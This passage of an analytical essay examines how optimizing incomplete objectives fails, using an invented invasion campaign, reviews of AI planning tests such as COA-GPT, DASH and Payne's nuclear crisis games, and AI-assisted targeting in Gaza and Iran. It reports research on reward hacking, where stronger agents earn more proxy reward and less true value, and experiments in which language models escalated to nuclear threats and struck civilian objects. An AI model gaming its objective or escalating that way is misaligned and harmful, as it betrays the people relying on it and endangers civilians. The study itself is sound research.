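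Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result is unsurprising and that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Their main theorem gives a condition under which it must be bad. For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition, because each further gain in a mentioned attribute is worth less and requires giving up more of the others. When the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually brings the person's true utility below any chosen level, provided some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

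The proof depends on the shared constraint. Plan B loses only because its guard battalion could otherwise join the assault. If the ministries were guarded by military police who were no use in an assault, the score would be the same with or without them, and the choice would depend on how the software breaks ties. The Allied military government detachments of 1944 were close to this case, although even they used trucks and rations. The more a victor's preparations for the peace draw on the same troops and transport as the battle, the more strongly a battlefield score will favour dropping them.

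In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first result but doubts that the main theorem explains when such objectives fail. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and it may not be that low. The theorem also rules out any measure of value with a worst possible outcome. He also objects that it describes only the long run and does not show how fast things get worse. His basic version of the model also has no uncertainty.

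These objections matter for a campaign. The chance of settlement cannot fall below zero, so a planner that starts from Plan A can lose at most 0.3W by neglecting settlement further, though that may be a very large loss. A staff also chooses among a finite number of plans, usually in a hurry, so it may stop planning well before the long run.

Neth proposes an easier condition to check, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds if something the objective omits is above its floor today and every possible state with that thing at its floor is worse than today's. Fully optimizing the objective will then leave matters worse than doing nothing. A country with a bad government but working courts and power stations probably meets the condition if its collapse into civil war would be worse for the invader than the old regime. A country already in ruins may not meet it.

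Naming every attribute does not remove the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that include everything the person cares about but trade the items off at the wrong rates. It calls a state efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling, and proves that for any efficient state with low true value, some wrongly weighted objective will lead a strong optimizer there. In one example, a restaurant manager cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but its best state under one such weighting sacrifices satisfaction completely.

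In the campaign, the size of W therefore matters as well as its presence. With W at 50, the settlement counts toward the score, but Plan A still wins. With W at a million, one extra percentage point in the chance of a settlement is worth 10,000 points, so the planner would accept 100,000 more deaths to get it. The theorem shows only that bad weightings exist, not how often people would choose them. An objective that includes everything that matters does at least rule out waste, while one that omits something does not.

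### Why a better optimizer can do worse

Two more plans, with W at 1,000, show what happens as the search improves. Plan C is clumsy. Columns get lost and units block each other's roads, so it takes 50 days and causes 300 deaths, and the long fighting leaves only a 0.25 chance of settlement. Plan D is very clever. It arms local militias to hold the supply road and bombs the ministries and power stations to paralyse the government. That saves three days and ten lives compared with Plan A but leaves a 0.1 chance of settlement.

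| Plan | Battlefield score | Chance of settlement | True value at W = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −80 | 0.25 | 170 |
| A | −30 | 0.3 | 270 |
| D | −26 | 0.1 | 74 |

A weak planner that improves on Plan C and stops at Plan A incidentally helps the settlement, because cutting waste is good for nearly everything. A stronger planner finds Plan D, which scores four points higher but loses almost 200 in true value. Once the waste is gone, any further gain in the score has to come at the expense of something the score leaves out.

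Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric version of this. They treat all possible ways of behaving as points in a solid whose flat faces are the limits on what is possible. The optimizer moves in the direction that raises its score fastest. If it starts inside the solid, and the scored aim and the true aim point less than 90 degrees apart, its first movement improves both. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along the surface, and the new direction may lead away from the true aim. The turn at each further face could do the same. This is less likely when the score is closer to the true aim.

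They also found that, across 30,400 data points from grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems, the true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. These were toy problems with randomly drawn rewards, so the figure can't be used to estimate the rate in war planning, but it does show that such a decline is common without being inevitable. The count also leaves out cases in which the true reward kept rising but ended short of its best value, which is what happens when a planner finds A and misses B.

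*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) varied the strength of the agent across nine pairings of an environment with a faulty reward. More capable agents tended to earn more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In four of the nine, the true reward dropped sharply at a threshold, though the two rewards had mostly been strongly correlated. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) also notes these sudden drops, which are a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from small mistakes first. A staff that had seen the step from C to A would reasonably expect the next version of the software to be even better.

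A stronger search also makes errors in the world model more dangerous. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that heavy optimization pushes a system towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores become unreliable. A campaign simulator checked against ordinary invasions might make reasonable estimates for ordinary plans. But if a planner searches a million plans for the highest estimated chance of peace, it is likely to choose one of those that the simulator overrates most.

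The most pessimistic result in this literature concerns agents far more powerful than a staff planning tool. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour would have been safe. Writing an objective that avoids this would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. They say that most examples of the problem so far have been benign. They also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results, much as stopping at Plan A does.

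Their agent chooses its policy knowing the true environment, so it never mistakenly gives both plans the same chance. Greater competence can therefore fix that error, provided it includes a better understanding of the enemy's society. But it cannot supply a missing W, because a planner that knows Plan D will wreck the country has no reason to reject it if the score doesn't count that damage.

### When leaving it out does no harm

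Sometimes the plan that is best for winning the battle is also best for the settlement. If the chances in the example are reversed, because a quick war leaves less wreckage and fewer grievances, the chance of a settlement is 0.6 under Plan A and 0.3 under Plan B. A's lead is then 20 + 0.3W, so leaving out the settlement term does not change the planner's choice.

The omission can be harmless even when the two aims compete for resources. Neth gives an example with two goods, x and y, that together cannot exceed 5. True value is x + 2y, but the objective counts only y. The optimizer drives x to its floor, as in the first result, but this is the right choice because each unit moved from x to y loses one point of true value and gains two. Likewise, a battlefield objective is harmless if a battalion is always worth more in the attack than on guard.

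That is plausible when the outcome of the battle is in doubt. Suppose the enemy is strong enough that splitting the force endangers the victory. Plan A now wins the war with probability 0.95 and Plan B with probability 0.4, and the earlier chances of settlement apply only after a victory. The overall chance of a settlement is 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.285, under A and 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, under B. Plan A is now better for the peace as well, unless B's chance of winning the war rises above 0.475. An army fighting for its country's survival can reasonably use a battlefield objective, as Eisenhower's order of 1944 more or less did, while somebody else works on the peace terms.

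Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a theorem for this case. They measure how much true value changes when a little more of the shared resource goes to each attribute. If the objective names the attributes where this change is largest, and the optimizer does not waste resources, then small improvements in the score also increase true value. The guarantee holds only near the starting point. In a campaign, another battalion in the attack adds a lot of value at the beginning and very little once the enemy army has broken, while a battalion outside a ministry becomes more valuable as the old government loses control, so an objective that names the right attributes in the first week can name the wrong ones by the third.

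A statistical argument also supports optimism. A plan's score is its true quality plus some error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes findings that optimization stays useful when true quality has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that extremely good plans are more common than extremely misleading scores. A plan with a very high score is then usually very good. This may well hold for a war fought only to expel an invader from a country whose government is ready to return. A planner that considered only the Iraqi army would have served the coalition well in Kuwait in 1991, but not in the rebellions that followed inside Iraq.

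The harmless case is therefore real, and perhaps common, but a record of wars in which victory and a good peace went together is not enough to show that a planner is in this case. The agents in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* went wrong even though their two rewards mostly agreed, because the agreement did not hold for the unusual behaviour that a strong optimizer found. Someone therefore has to estimate the settlement under each of the few plans that the planner would rank highest.

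The danger also depends on the relative strength of the two armies. A very strong army attacking a weak one would win with either plan, so Plan B's guards put nothing at risk and the omission loses the full 0.3W. A planner that did well in exercises against an equal opponent, where concentrating the force was right, would also recommend concentrating it against the weak army.

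## What tests of AI planners measure and what the models leave out

In published exercises for AI planning tools, researchers score performance only until the fighting stops. Most of these exercises test tools that draft courses of action for a single battle or air mission. A few put general-purpose language models into crisis games as advisers or heads of state. None of the researchers set out to study war termination, so how much their results apply to it depends on what they asked the software to do and what they measured.

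### A river crossing in a computer game

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early system from the US Army Research Laboratory that gives a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, instructions and excerpts from military doctrine. An officer types in the mission, the terrain and a list of units, and within seconds gets several courses of action that assign each unit a task. The officer picks one and asks for changes in plain English.

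In the test scenario, Operation TigerClaw, an American task force attacks across a river with four bridges. The system's written instructions were to move the force east, "destroy all hostile forces" and finally seize an objective called Lion East. The plans ran in a modified version of StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game whose tanks and vehicles stood in for real armour and mechanised infantry. The attackers had 16 units and the defenders had 17.

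A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and for each retreat back over a bridge. If all 16 attackers cross, all 17 defenders are destroyed and the attack loses four units, the score is 160 + 170 − 40, or 290. The scoring lists no points for taking Lion East, the military objective, so a plan gets credit toward it only by crossing bridges and destroying enemy units. The system's input describes two armies, a river and four bridges but no inhabitants, so the test cannot measure how a plan would treat civilians on the east bank.

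Post-conflict aims are left out before any plan is scored. The doctrine excerpts given to GPT-4 cover forms of manoeuvre such as envelopment and penetration, offensive tasks from first contact to pursuit, and three kinds of defence. They do not cover stability operations, which include protecting civilians and restoring services and which the US Army's manuals put alongside attack and defence. The plan can also use only two commands. One sends a unit to a point and has it fight whatever it meets on the way, and the other attacks a particular enemy unit. GPT-4's training text surely included a good deal about occupied cities, but it had no command for leaving a company to guard a waterworks, and the nearest available order was to attack towards it.

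COA-GPT writes a plan from its prompt, and the researchers then run the plan several times and add up the points. The language model never searches for a higher total, so the theorem about unscored things sinking to their minimum doesn't apply directly. But the total helps decide which system looks best. Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with reinforcement learning agents, and concluded that it produced "strategically sound" plans faster. In this test, a strategically sound plan is one that gets across the river and destroys the defenders. Even the human feedback was about combat. The researchers used the same two messages each time, one telling the aircraft to engage the enemy's aircraft and the other sending the scout to a bridge and most of the ground force towards the enemy artillery.

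### The Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force ran three larger experiments in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, AI tools and human staff had to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. The tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff wrote three in about 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The tools were about 400 times faster per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, said the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The developers had two weeks to build the tools.

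DASH-3 followed in Las Vegas that September, with American, Canadian and British operators, six companies and an in-house Air Force team. According to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, AI systems produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool reached 97 per cent "viability and tactical validity", and 48 per cent of the human plans passed.

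Henley gives no criteria for "viable". The closest thing is a list of what the tools took into account, from Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the development work. He listed risk, fuel, time constraints, force packaging (the mix of aircraft and supporting units that go together) and routing. As far as outsiders can tell, then, a viable plan is one that the forces could carry out with acceptable risk. Both plans in the invented campaign, the 20-day rush to the capital and the 35-day advance that guards the ministries, would presumably pass such a test, which does not compare the outcomes of workable plans.

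The gap between 97 and 48 also probably overstates the AI tools' advantage in tactical skill. The 97 is for the best of several tools, while the 48 is for the human participants in general. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. The people and the tools received about 20 pages of briefing, and people under time pressure forgot parts of it. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the data and spreadsheets beforehand so that its software could read them. Ohlund said that none of the six company tools was ready for operational use, and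 that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in his team's framework.

The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers' staff added closed airfields and delays by hand, a practice they call white carding. They could add a looted ministry or an uncooperative mayor in the same way. They knew to add weather because it regularly disrupts flying, but few people who design air exercises have had to run a town.

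### Where the political aim is supposed to come from

Defenders of these tools can fairly answer that the tools are tactical, and that a river-crossing plan does not need to cover postwar government. A battalion gets its purpose from the brigade above it, and so on up to the government, and the DASH-3 briefing included a statement of the commander's intent. Keeping the software to its task also has merit, since few people would want a battalion's planning aid to decide who should run the next province. On this view, the tests measure what the tools are meant to do, and the lack of political content in the scores is no cause for alarm.

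That answer is good for an airstrike or a damaged runway, but weaker for a ground force that has taken a city, because guarding a ministry is a battalion's job, and the battalion will do it only if it is ordered to or its planners think of it. The answer is weaker still if the same designs are used to plan campaigns, where there may be only one or two headquarters between the plan and the political aim.

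*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design for automating military planning from the reading of orders to the choice of a plan. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry and Kim at its defence research agency. The design covers tactics and operational art, the level at which staffs plan campaigns, but excludes strategy because it involves diplomacy and politics. At the operational level, the paper defines the objective as the "core" of the enemy's forces, such as the command post of a group army. The system would simulate each friendly plan against the most likely enemy plan and compare the options mainly on probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. In the worked example, the end state is that the enemy is neutralised within the operational area.

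The example is only an illustration, and the design could take in a political aim in some places. A language model would read the orders of the two headquarters above and extract the commander's intent, along with "implied" tasks that the mission requires but the orders don't state. If the corps order said that the city must have running water a week after its capture, the software might infer that a battalion should secure the waterworks. The design also includes civil considerations such as hospitals and heritage sites, but only as factors that may influence the operation, and it does not measure what the operation does to them. The aim would also have to be kept each time a headquarters rewrote the orders for the level below. In Vietnam, by Micciche's account, it was lost before the orders reached the field, so a model could not have recovered it from them.

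Some American programmes already aim at the theatre level. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Thunderforge, a programme contracted in March 2025 to a team of Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The system is meant to draft operations plans and orders and war-game courses of action automatically, under human oversight, first for the American commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

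The Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), issued a memorandum on AI strategy on 9 January. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Defense One (2026) noted that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial models, but that the new strategy is far more specific about how to do it. American policy therefore extends AI agents to campaign planning, so the argument that the tools are merely tactical does not apply to everything the Pentagon intends to build.

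The memorandum does not explain what the agents will do in campaign planning, and it does not mention end states, stabilisation or diplomats' share of a campaign. These omissions prove little, since the memorandum is a plan for adopting technology and has classified annexes. The department wants metrics for speed of deployment, operational cycle time, how much people use a system and "mission impact", and it plans to base future funding decisions mainly on the last two. Mission impact could in principle include the political result of an operation, but the leading projects report progress every month, and a month is too short to judge whether a settlement is lasting.

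The memorandum also makes it harder to test whether a model accounts for the aftermath of a campaign. The department wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, so testers would have about a month to check each one. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where rules can slow fielding. The secretary writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning a mismatch between what a system does and what people want from it.

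### Whether a language model would bring it up

COA-GPT and Thunderforge rely on language models, whose training data gives some grounds for optimism. It includes histories of occupations and older American joint doctrine, which divided a campaign into numbered phases ending with stabilisation and the handover to civil authority. A model that imitated a standard American plan might therefore include a heading for the postwar phase without being prompted. But the American plan for Iraq in 2003 had a postwar phase too, and the invaders still lacked a workable way to occupy the country. A useful test would therefore check whether the model had assigned any troops and trucks to that phase.

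The US Army War College ran exercises in July 2025 that bear on what models include without being prompted. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two of them in *AI Command and Staff*. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 1 July, students on the Army strategists' basic course had to propose an American policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. The lead facilitator remarked at the end that students had been failing to address Taiwan since it dropped out of the news. These students also left it out of their papers. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and the model did not prompt them to consider it. The students did improve on the model's first recommendation in one respect, by making their final proposal much less aggressive.

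This resembles the problem of war termination. Taiwan was outside the problem as written but important to any sensible answer, as the government of a captured country would be in a campaign plan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason "abductively", meaning they cannot make inferences about unprecedented situations, and that no amount of prompting would help. That seems too strong, since GPT-4o's training text must have linked Taiwan with China many times. A simpler explanation is that the model answered the question it was given, and nobody asked it what the students had missed. If so, the failure is easier to fix than Wilcox and Metcalf think, but only for a staff that already suspects it has missed something.

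The other exercise, on 18 July, was a war game for officers training for the staff of a theatre army. One team could use Donovan. The organisers were wary after earlier experiments and discouraged the team from using it at first. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan it produced looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it. About thirty minutes into play, the team realised that the plan could not work. One member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

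The team recovered because the game exposed the mistake when units needed resources that weren't there. A first draft that omits the period after the fighting could anchor a staff in the same way, but a war game that ends with the battle would never reveal the omission, and the officers would finish the exercise believing that the plan had worked.

Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They describe one incident from each exercise, but they don't compare the results with those of a team that worked without AI throughout, or count how often the system raised something useful. They also argue against handing staff work to AI agents, so they had a reason to notice failures. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors may raise more issues unprompted.

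### Twenty-one games with a winner

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides much more data on what recent language models do in a crisis when they make the decisions themselves. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a confrontation loosely based on the early Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

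On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne assigned to them.

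Eight of the options were concessions, including a symbolic gesture of restraint, several sizes of withdrawal, and an offer to cease military activities and propose a ceasefire. No model chose any of them in roughly 650 choices. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times. Payne concludes that no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, only less violence, and calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

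Payne's conclusion depends partly on his labels. He counts a return to the start line as the status quo, but for an army that has gained ground, it is a withdrawal. The coalition's main demand in 1990 was that Iraq withdraw in this way. Even so, it is striking that no model ever proposed a ceasefire, because a model could have done so in any position, even when it was winning.

The rules of the game explain some of it. A game ends in one of four ways: the balance of territory reaches five points in one side's favour, a state surrenders, both sides launch everything in the same turn, or time runs out. No rule lets the two players agree to stop. A model that proposed a ceasefire would gain nothing except perhaps a change in its opponent's next prediction, and it would lose ground, because territory moves towards whichever side took the more escalatory action that turn. A state can lose on the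 territorial balance whether or not anyone in it is willing to stop fighting. That differs from most real wars, where, as Strachan argues, the government, the army and the people may each have their own view on whether to stop.

The same point follows from the bargaining account of war. In the earlier example of the disputed province, the range of deals between 50 and 70 existed only because a deal would spare both sides the losses of fighting. In Payne's game the armies do suffer losses, sometimes enormous ones, but the side with more territory wins, so a player that cares only about winning has no reason to negotiate. The example gives the same result if the 10-point losses are removed. Both sides then value fighting at exactly its expected result, the range shrinks to the single point of 60, and neither gains by settling.

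The instructions did not, however, require the models to care only about winning. Payne says he assumed they would seek their state's security and did not spell this out. GPT-5.2 often behaved as though it had other aims. When it did use nuclear weapons, it limited the strikes to military targets and avoided cities, although the rules gave no credit for this. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that a language model can consider something the score leaves out. What it considered was how to fight, and the reasoning Payne quotes is otherwise mostly about credibility, territory and escalation.

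The scenario descriptions, however, discouraged concessions. In one, the players learned that backing down would make allies reconsider their commitments. In another, the stronger power learned that it would trigger challenges around the world. In a third, whoever hesitated faced total annihilation, and in a fourth the enemy was planning to overthrow the government and perhaps execute its leaders. A human player with those instructions might not have offered a ceasefire either, and Payne did not run the game with people. His results show how these models behave when they are told that concessions are disastrous. Real leaders hear such advice in a crisis, so the test has some value, but it does not show what the models would do with a neutral briefing.

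One game suggests that the models were not only following the prompt. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for the full 40 turns. Both sides kept the crisis at a low level, going no further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, while one slowly lost territory. Both were cautious and had plenty of time, but neither proposed a ceasefire.

Payne also looked for signs that the models recognised what Clausewitz called the culminating point, after which an attacker starts to lose its advantage and would do better to consolidate. Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally reasoned this way, and in one game it judged that it was time to secure its gains without overreaching. More often the models pressed on, possibly because no option on the list would have let them secure what they had won.

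### What a deadline changes

Payne ran nine games without a stated deadline and twelve with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 won, 0 lost | 2 won, 4 lost |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 won, 4 lost | 6 won, 2 lost |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 won, 3 lost | 3 won, 5 lost |

Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. For each game, Payne recorded the highest point a model reached on his escalation scale, where 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward and 850 means threatening to destroy cities. GPT-5.2's median was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

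Among the published experiments, the deadline games come closest to showing the effect of a short planning horizon. Whoever held more territory on the final turn won, and nothing that happened afterwards could affect the result. Two of the games ended in nuclear knockouts exactly at the deadline, so they left out the aftermath that a real government would have had to live with.

Payne acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of deadlines, because he wrote them into particular scenarios instead of adding them to otherwise identical ones. The deadline scenarios included the threatened first strike and the overthrow of the government, which would justify extreme measures with or without a deadline. There were also only 21 games, so each cell in the table covers very few, and a few different results would change the pattern. Still, the pattern holds in the two less extreme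 deadline scenarios, a race for minerals and a standoff over territory, where GPT-5.2 won all four of its games.

A model can look careful in an untimed test and behave quite differently under time pressure, which is a practical problem for planning staffs. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, in which human raters reward answers they approve of, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that time pressure could overcome, though he cannot confirm this from outside the company. If he is right, a model that reliably mentioned the civilian population in an untimed exercise might leave it out when a headquarters needs a plan by morning. DASH shows that people also forget things under pressure, but staffs already know this about people and write checklists for them.

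OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since February 2026, superseding the three that Payne tested, as he expected. Those three behaved very differently from each other in identical scenarios, so there is no good basis for predicting what the current ones would do. They might negotiate more readily, or they might be better at winning the game as written.

### What the other war games count

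Other experiments with language models have mostly measured escalation or harm to civilians. Payne summarises two from 2024. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the other, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

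Drinkall's study comes closer to measuring the aftermath of war. It ran 90 simulated crises with three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, and measured how often they struck civilian objects and "dual-use" objects, which serve both civilians and soldiers. It also put a value on the civilian deaths each strike would cause. All three models attacked civilian objects, LLaMA 3.1 about 3.5 times per simulation and Gemini 2.5 about 0.9 times. The average simulated harm per strike rose during the crises, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

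Those measures capture part of what a settlement depends on, since people who have lost relatives and electricity are harder to govern. But a plan that hit only barracks and tanks could score perfectly on all of them and still have nobody ready to police the capital. Drinkall tested for violations of known limits because strategic decisions rarely have a single right answer. International law limits what an army may strike, but no comparable rule defines a good peace. Vego concedes that there isn't even an agreed method for the earlier step of turning a political purpose into a military objective. Researchers who want to score how a plan handles the peace must first decide what a good peace is, which may be one reason the published scores keep to deaths and territory.

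None of these experiments scored a plan for its termination criteria, the troops it set aside for policing or government, or any other task after the fighting. None reported a model raising such matters unasked, though most were not designed to look for this. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret. Payne has put his full results online, including about 780,000 words of the models' reasoning, so anyone could count, at little expense, how many of those words concern what either country would be like after the crisis.

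## AI-assisted targeting in the Gaza and Iran wars

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran both used AI to find targets faster than their staffs could have alone, and neither war has produced a political settlement. That failure is hard to blame on the tools, because they nominated targets while politicians set the aims of both campaigns. For the same reason, the two wars are a poor test of an AI campaign planner. They do show what can happen when only one part of planning becomes much faster.

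### Gaza

Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender for years to combine intelligence and recommend targets, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), written by an American air force officer. In press accounts, Gospel mainly recommends buildings and Lavender recommends people. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

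The Israeli government's declared aims were to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force and to bring the hostages home. They did not include a plan for who would govern Gaza after Hamas. In May 2024 the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, complained on television that he had been raising the question in cabinet since October without getting an answer. He asked the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to rule out Israeli civilian or military rule. Days later Benny Gantz, another member of the war cabinet, gave Netanyahu three weeks to adopt a plan that included a temporary civilian administration. Netanyahu maintained that discussing postwar Gaza was meaningless while Hamas survived. Gantz resigned in June, and Netanyahu dismissed Gallant in November.

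Fast targeting did not stop Israeli leaders from thinking about how the war would end. Two of the three voting members of the war cabinet were arguing about it in public. The third had the power to decide, but any decision might have caused his coalition to collapse.

The ceasefire of October 2025 followed an American plan. Israel and Hamas exchanged hostages for prisoners and Israeli troops pulled back to an agreed line, but the parties left Hamas's disarmament and the government of Gaza for later. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that, as of 1 December 2026, Israel's caretaker government had authorised a pilot deployment of a multinational force but had not approved the new police force or the committee of technocrats meant to replace Hamas.

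### What Maven produced

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use computer vision to find militant hideouts in drone footage. The software company Palantir has since turned it into the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes its use in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Commanders could choose a type of target, such as missile batteries or senior enemy commanders, and get a list ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

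The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven also generated courses of action. He said these covered the direction of attack, munitions and similar details for a strike, not a campaign, and that Maven also picked the unit best placed to carry out the strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the *Guardian*, adds that Maven considered weapon stocks and past performance and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. None of these functions requires information about who would govern Iran.

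A commander who wanted to leave someone with the authority to sign a peace could in principle have served that political aim by moving certain leaders down the ranking or off it. Klare does not explain how the system judged importance. The question mattered because the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. O'Connor's *Newsweek* article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) counts him among the targets struck with Maven's help. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) attributes his death and those of dozens of other leaders to Israel.

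American forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the command that runs American operations in the Middle East, gives a total of more than 11,000 by 28 March. Another edition gives more than 13,000 by 6 April, so O'Connor's figure of 13,000 at the one-month mark is a few days early. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day over 38 days.

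Maven's share of the 13,000 targets is unclear. The military had spent two months massing forces near Iran, enough time for a staff to prepare a long target list by older methods. Fast software probably helped most with the "dynamic" targets, about 4,000 of the total, which appeared once aircraft were already in the air. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

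### Aims that moved

Most of the statements in this table come from the Congressional Research Service and Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026). The March entries also draw on Michigan Public (2026) and Axios' *Trump's Iran war messaging is all over the map* (2026). Every entry is a public position President Donald Trump took or an agreement he made.

| Date in 2026 | Stated aim or ending |
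|---|---|
| 28 February | Destroy Iran's missiles and navy, after which Iranians should "take over your government" |
| 2 March | Destroy the missiles and navy, prevent a nuclear weapon, end Iran's support for armed groups abroad |
| By 10 March | "Unconditional surrender", with Trump helping to pick the next leader |
| 13 March | American dominance, whether or not Iran said it had surrendered |
| 23 March | "Automatically a regime change", because the previous leaders were dead |
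| 7 April | A ceasefire, provided that Iran opened the Strait of Hormuz |
| 17 June | A memorandum ending hostilities, with 60 days to negotiate a final deal |
| 8 July | The memorandum is "over" |
| 19 August | "Economic warfare and isolation" |

Trump asked for a say in choosing Iran's leader while his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied that regime change was the goal. When reporters asked Hegseth on 10 March how far the war had progressed, he said it was up to Trump "whether it's the beginning, the middle or the end" (Fortune, 2026). In late August the treasury secretary said sanctions would make Iran want to negotiate, and Trump wrote the next day that he wasn't trying to force it to.

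The aim of keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon did stay constant. But the Congressional Research Service notes that CENTCOM's list of 13 target categories on 6 April did not include nuclear facilities, although General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said two days later that American forces had hit 80 per cent of Iran's nuclear industrial base. Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of enriched uranium is believed to lie under three sites bombed in 2025. *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (Price, 2026) reports that experts think seizing the uranium without Iran's permission would take a sizable ground force. Adding more air targets would not have achieved the aim, which Trump later called "number one", because it needed Iranian consent or an occupation.

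Reopening the Strait of Hormuz also became one of Washington's main objectives during the war. The strait, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil, had been open until Iran largely closed it in response to the bombing.

The official account of success relied heavily on counting. Hegseth said on 8 April that the military had achieved "every single objective on plan, on schedule", and the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) supports the claim with Caine's figures for air defences, missile stores, command posts and sunken ships. Even as measures of military damage, these figures are disputed. In May, unnamed sources familiar with intelligence assessments told reporters that Iran still had as much as 75 per cent of its mobile missile launchers and 70 per cent of its pre-war missile stockpile.

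### The exhausted list

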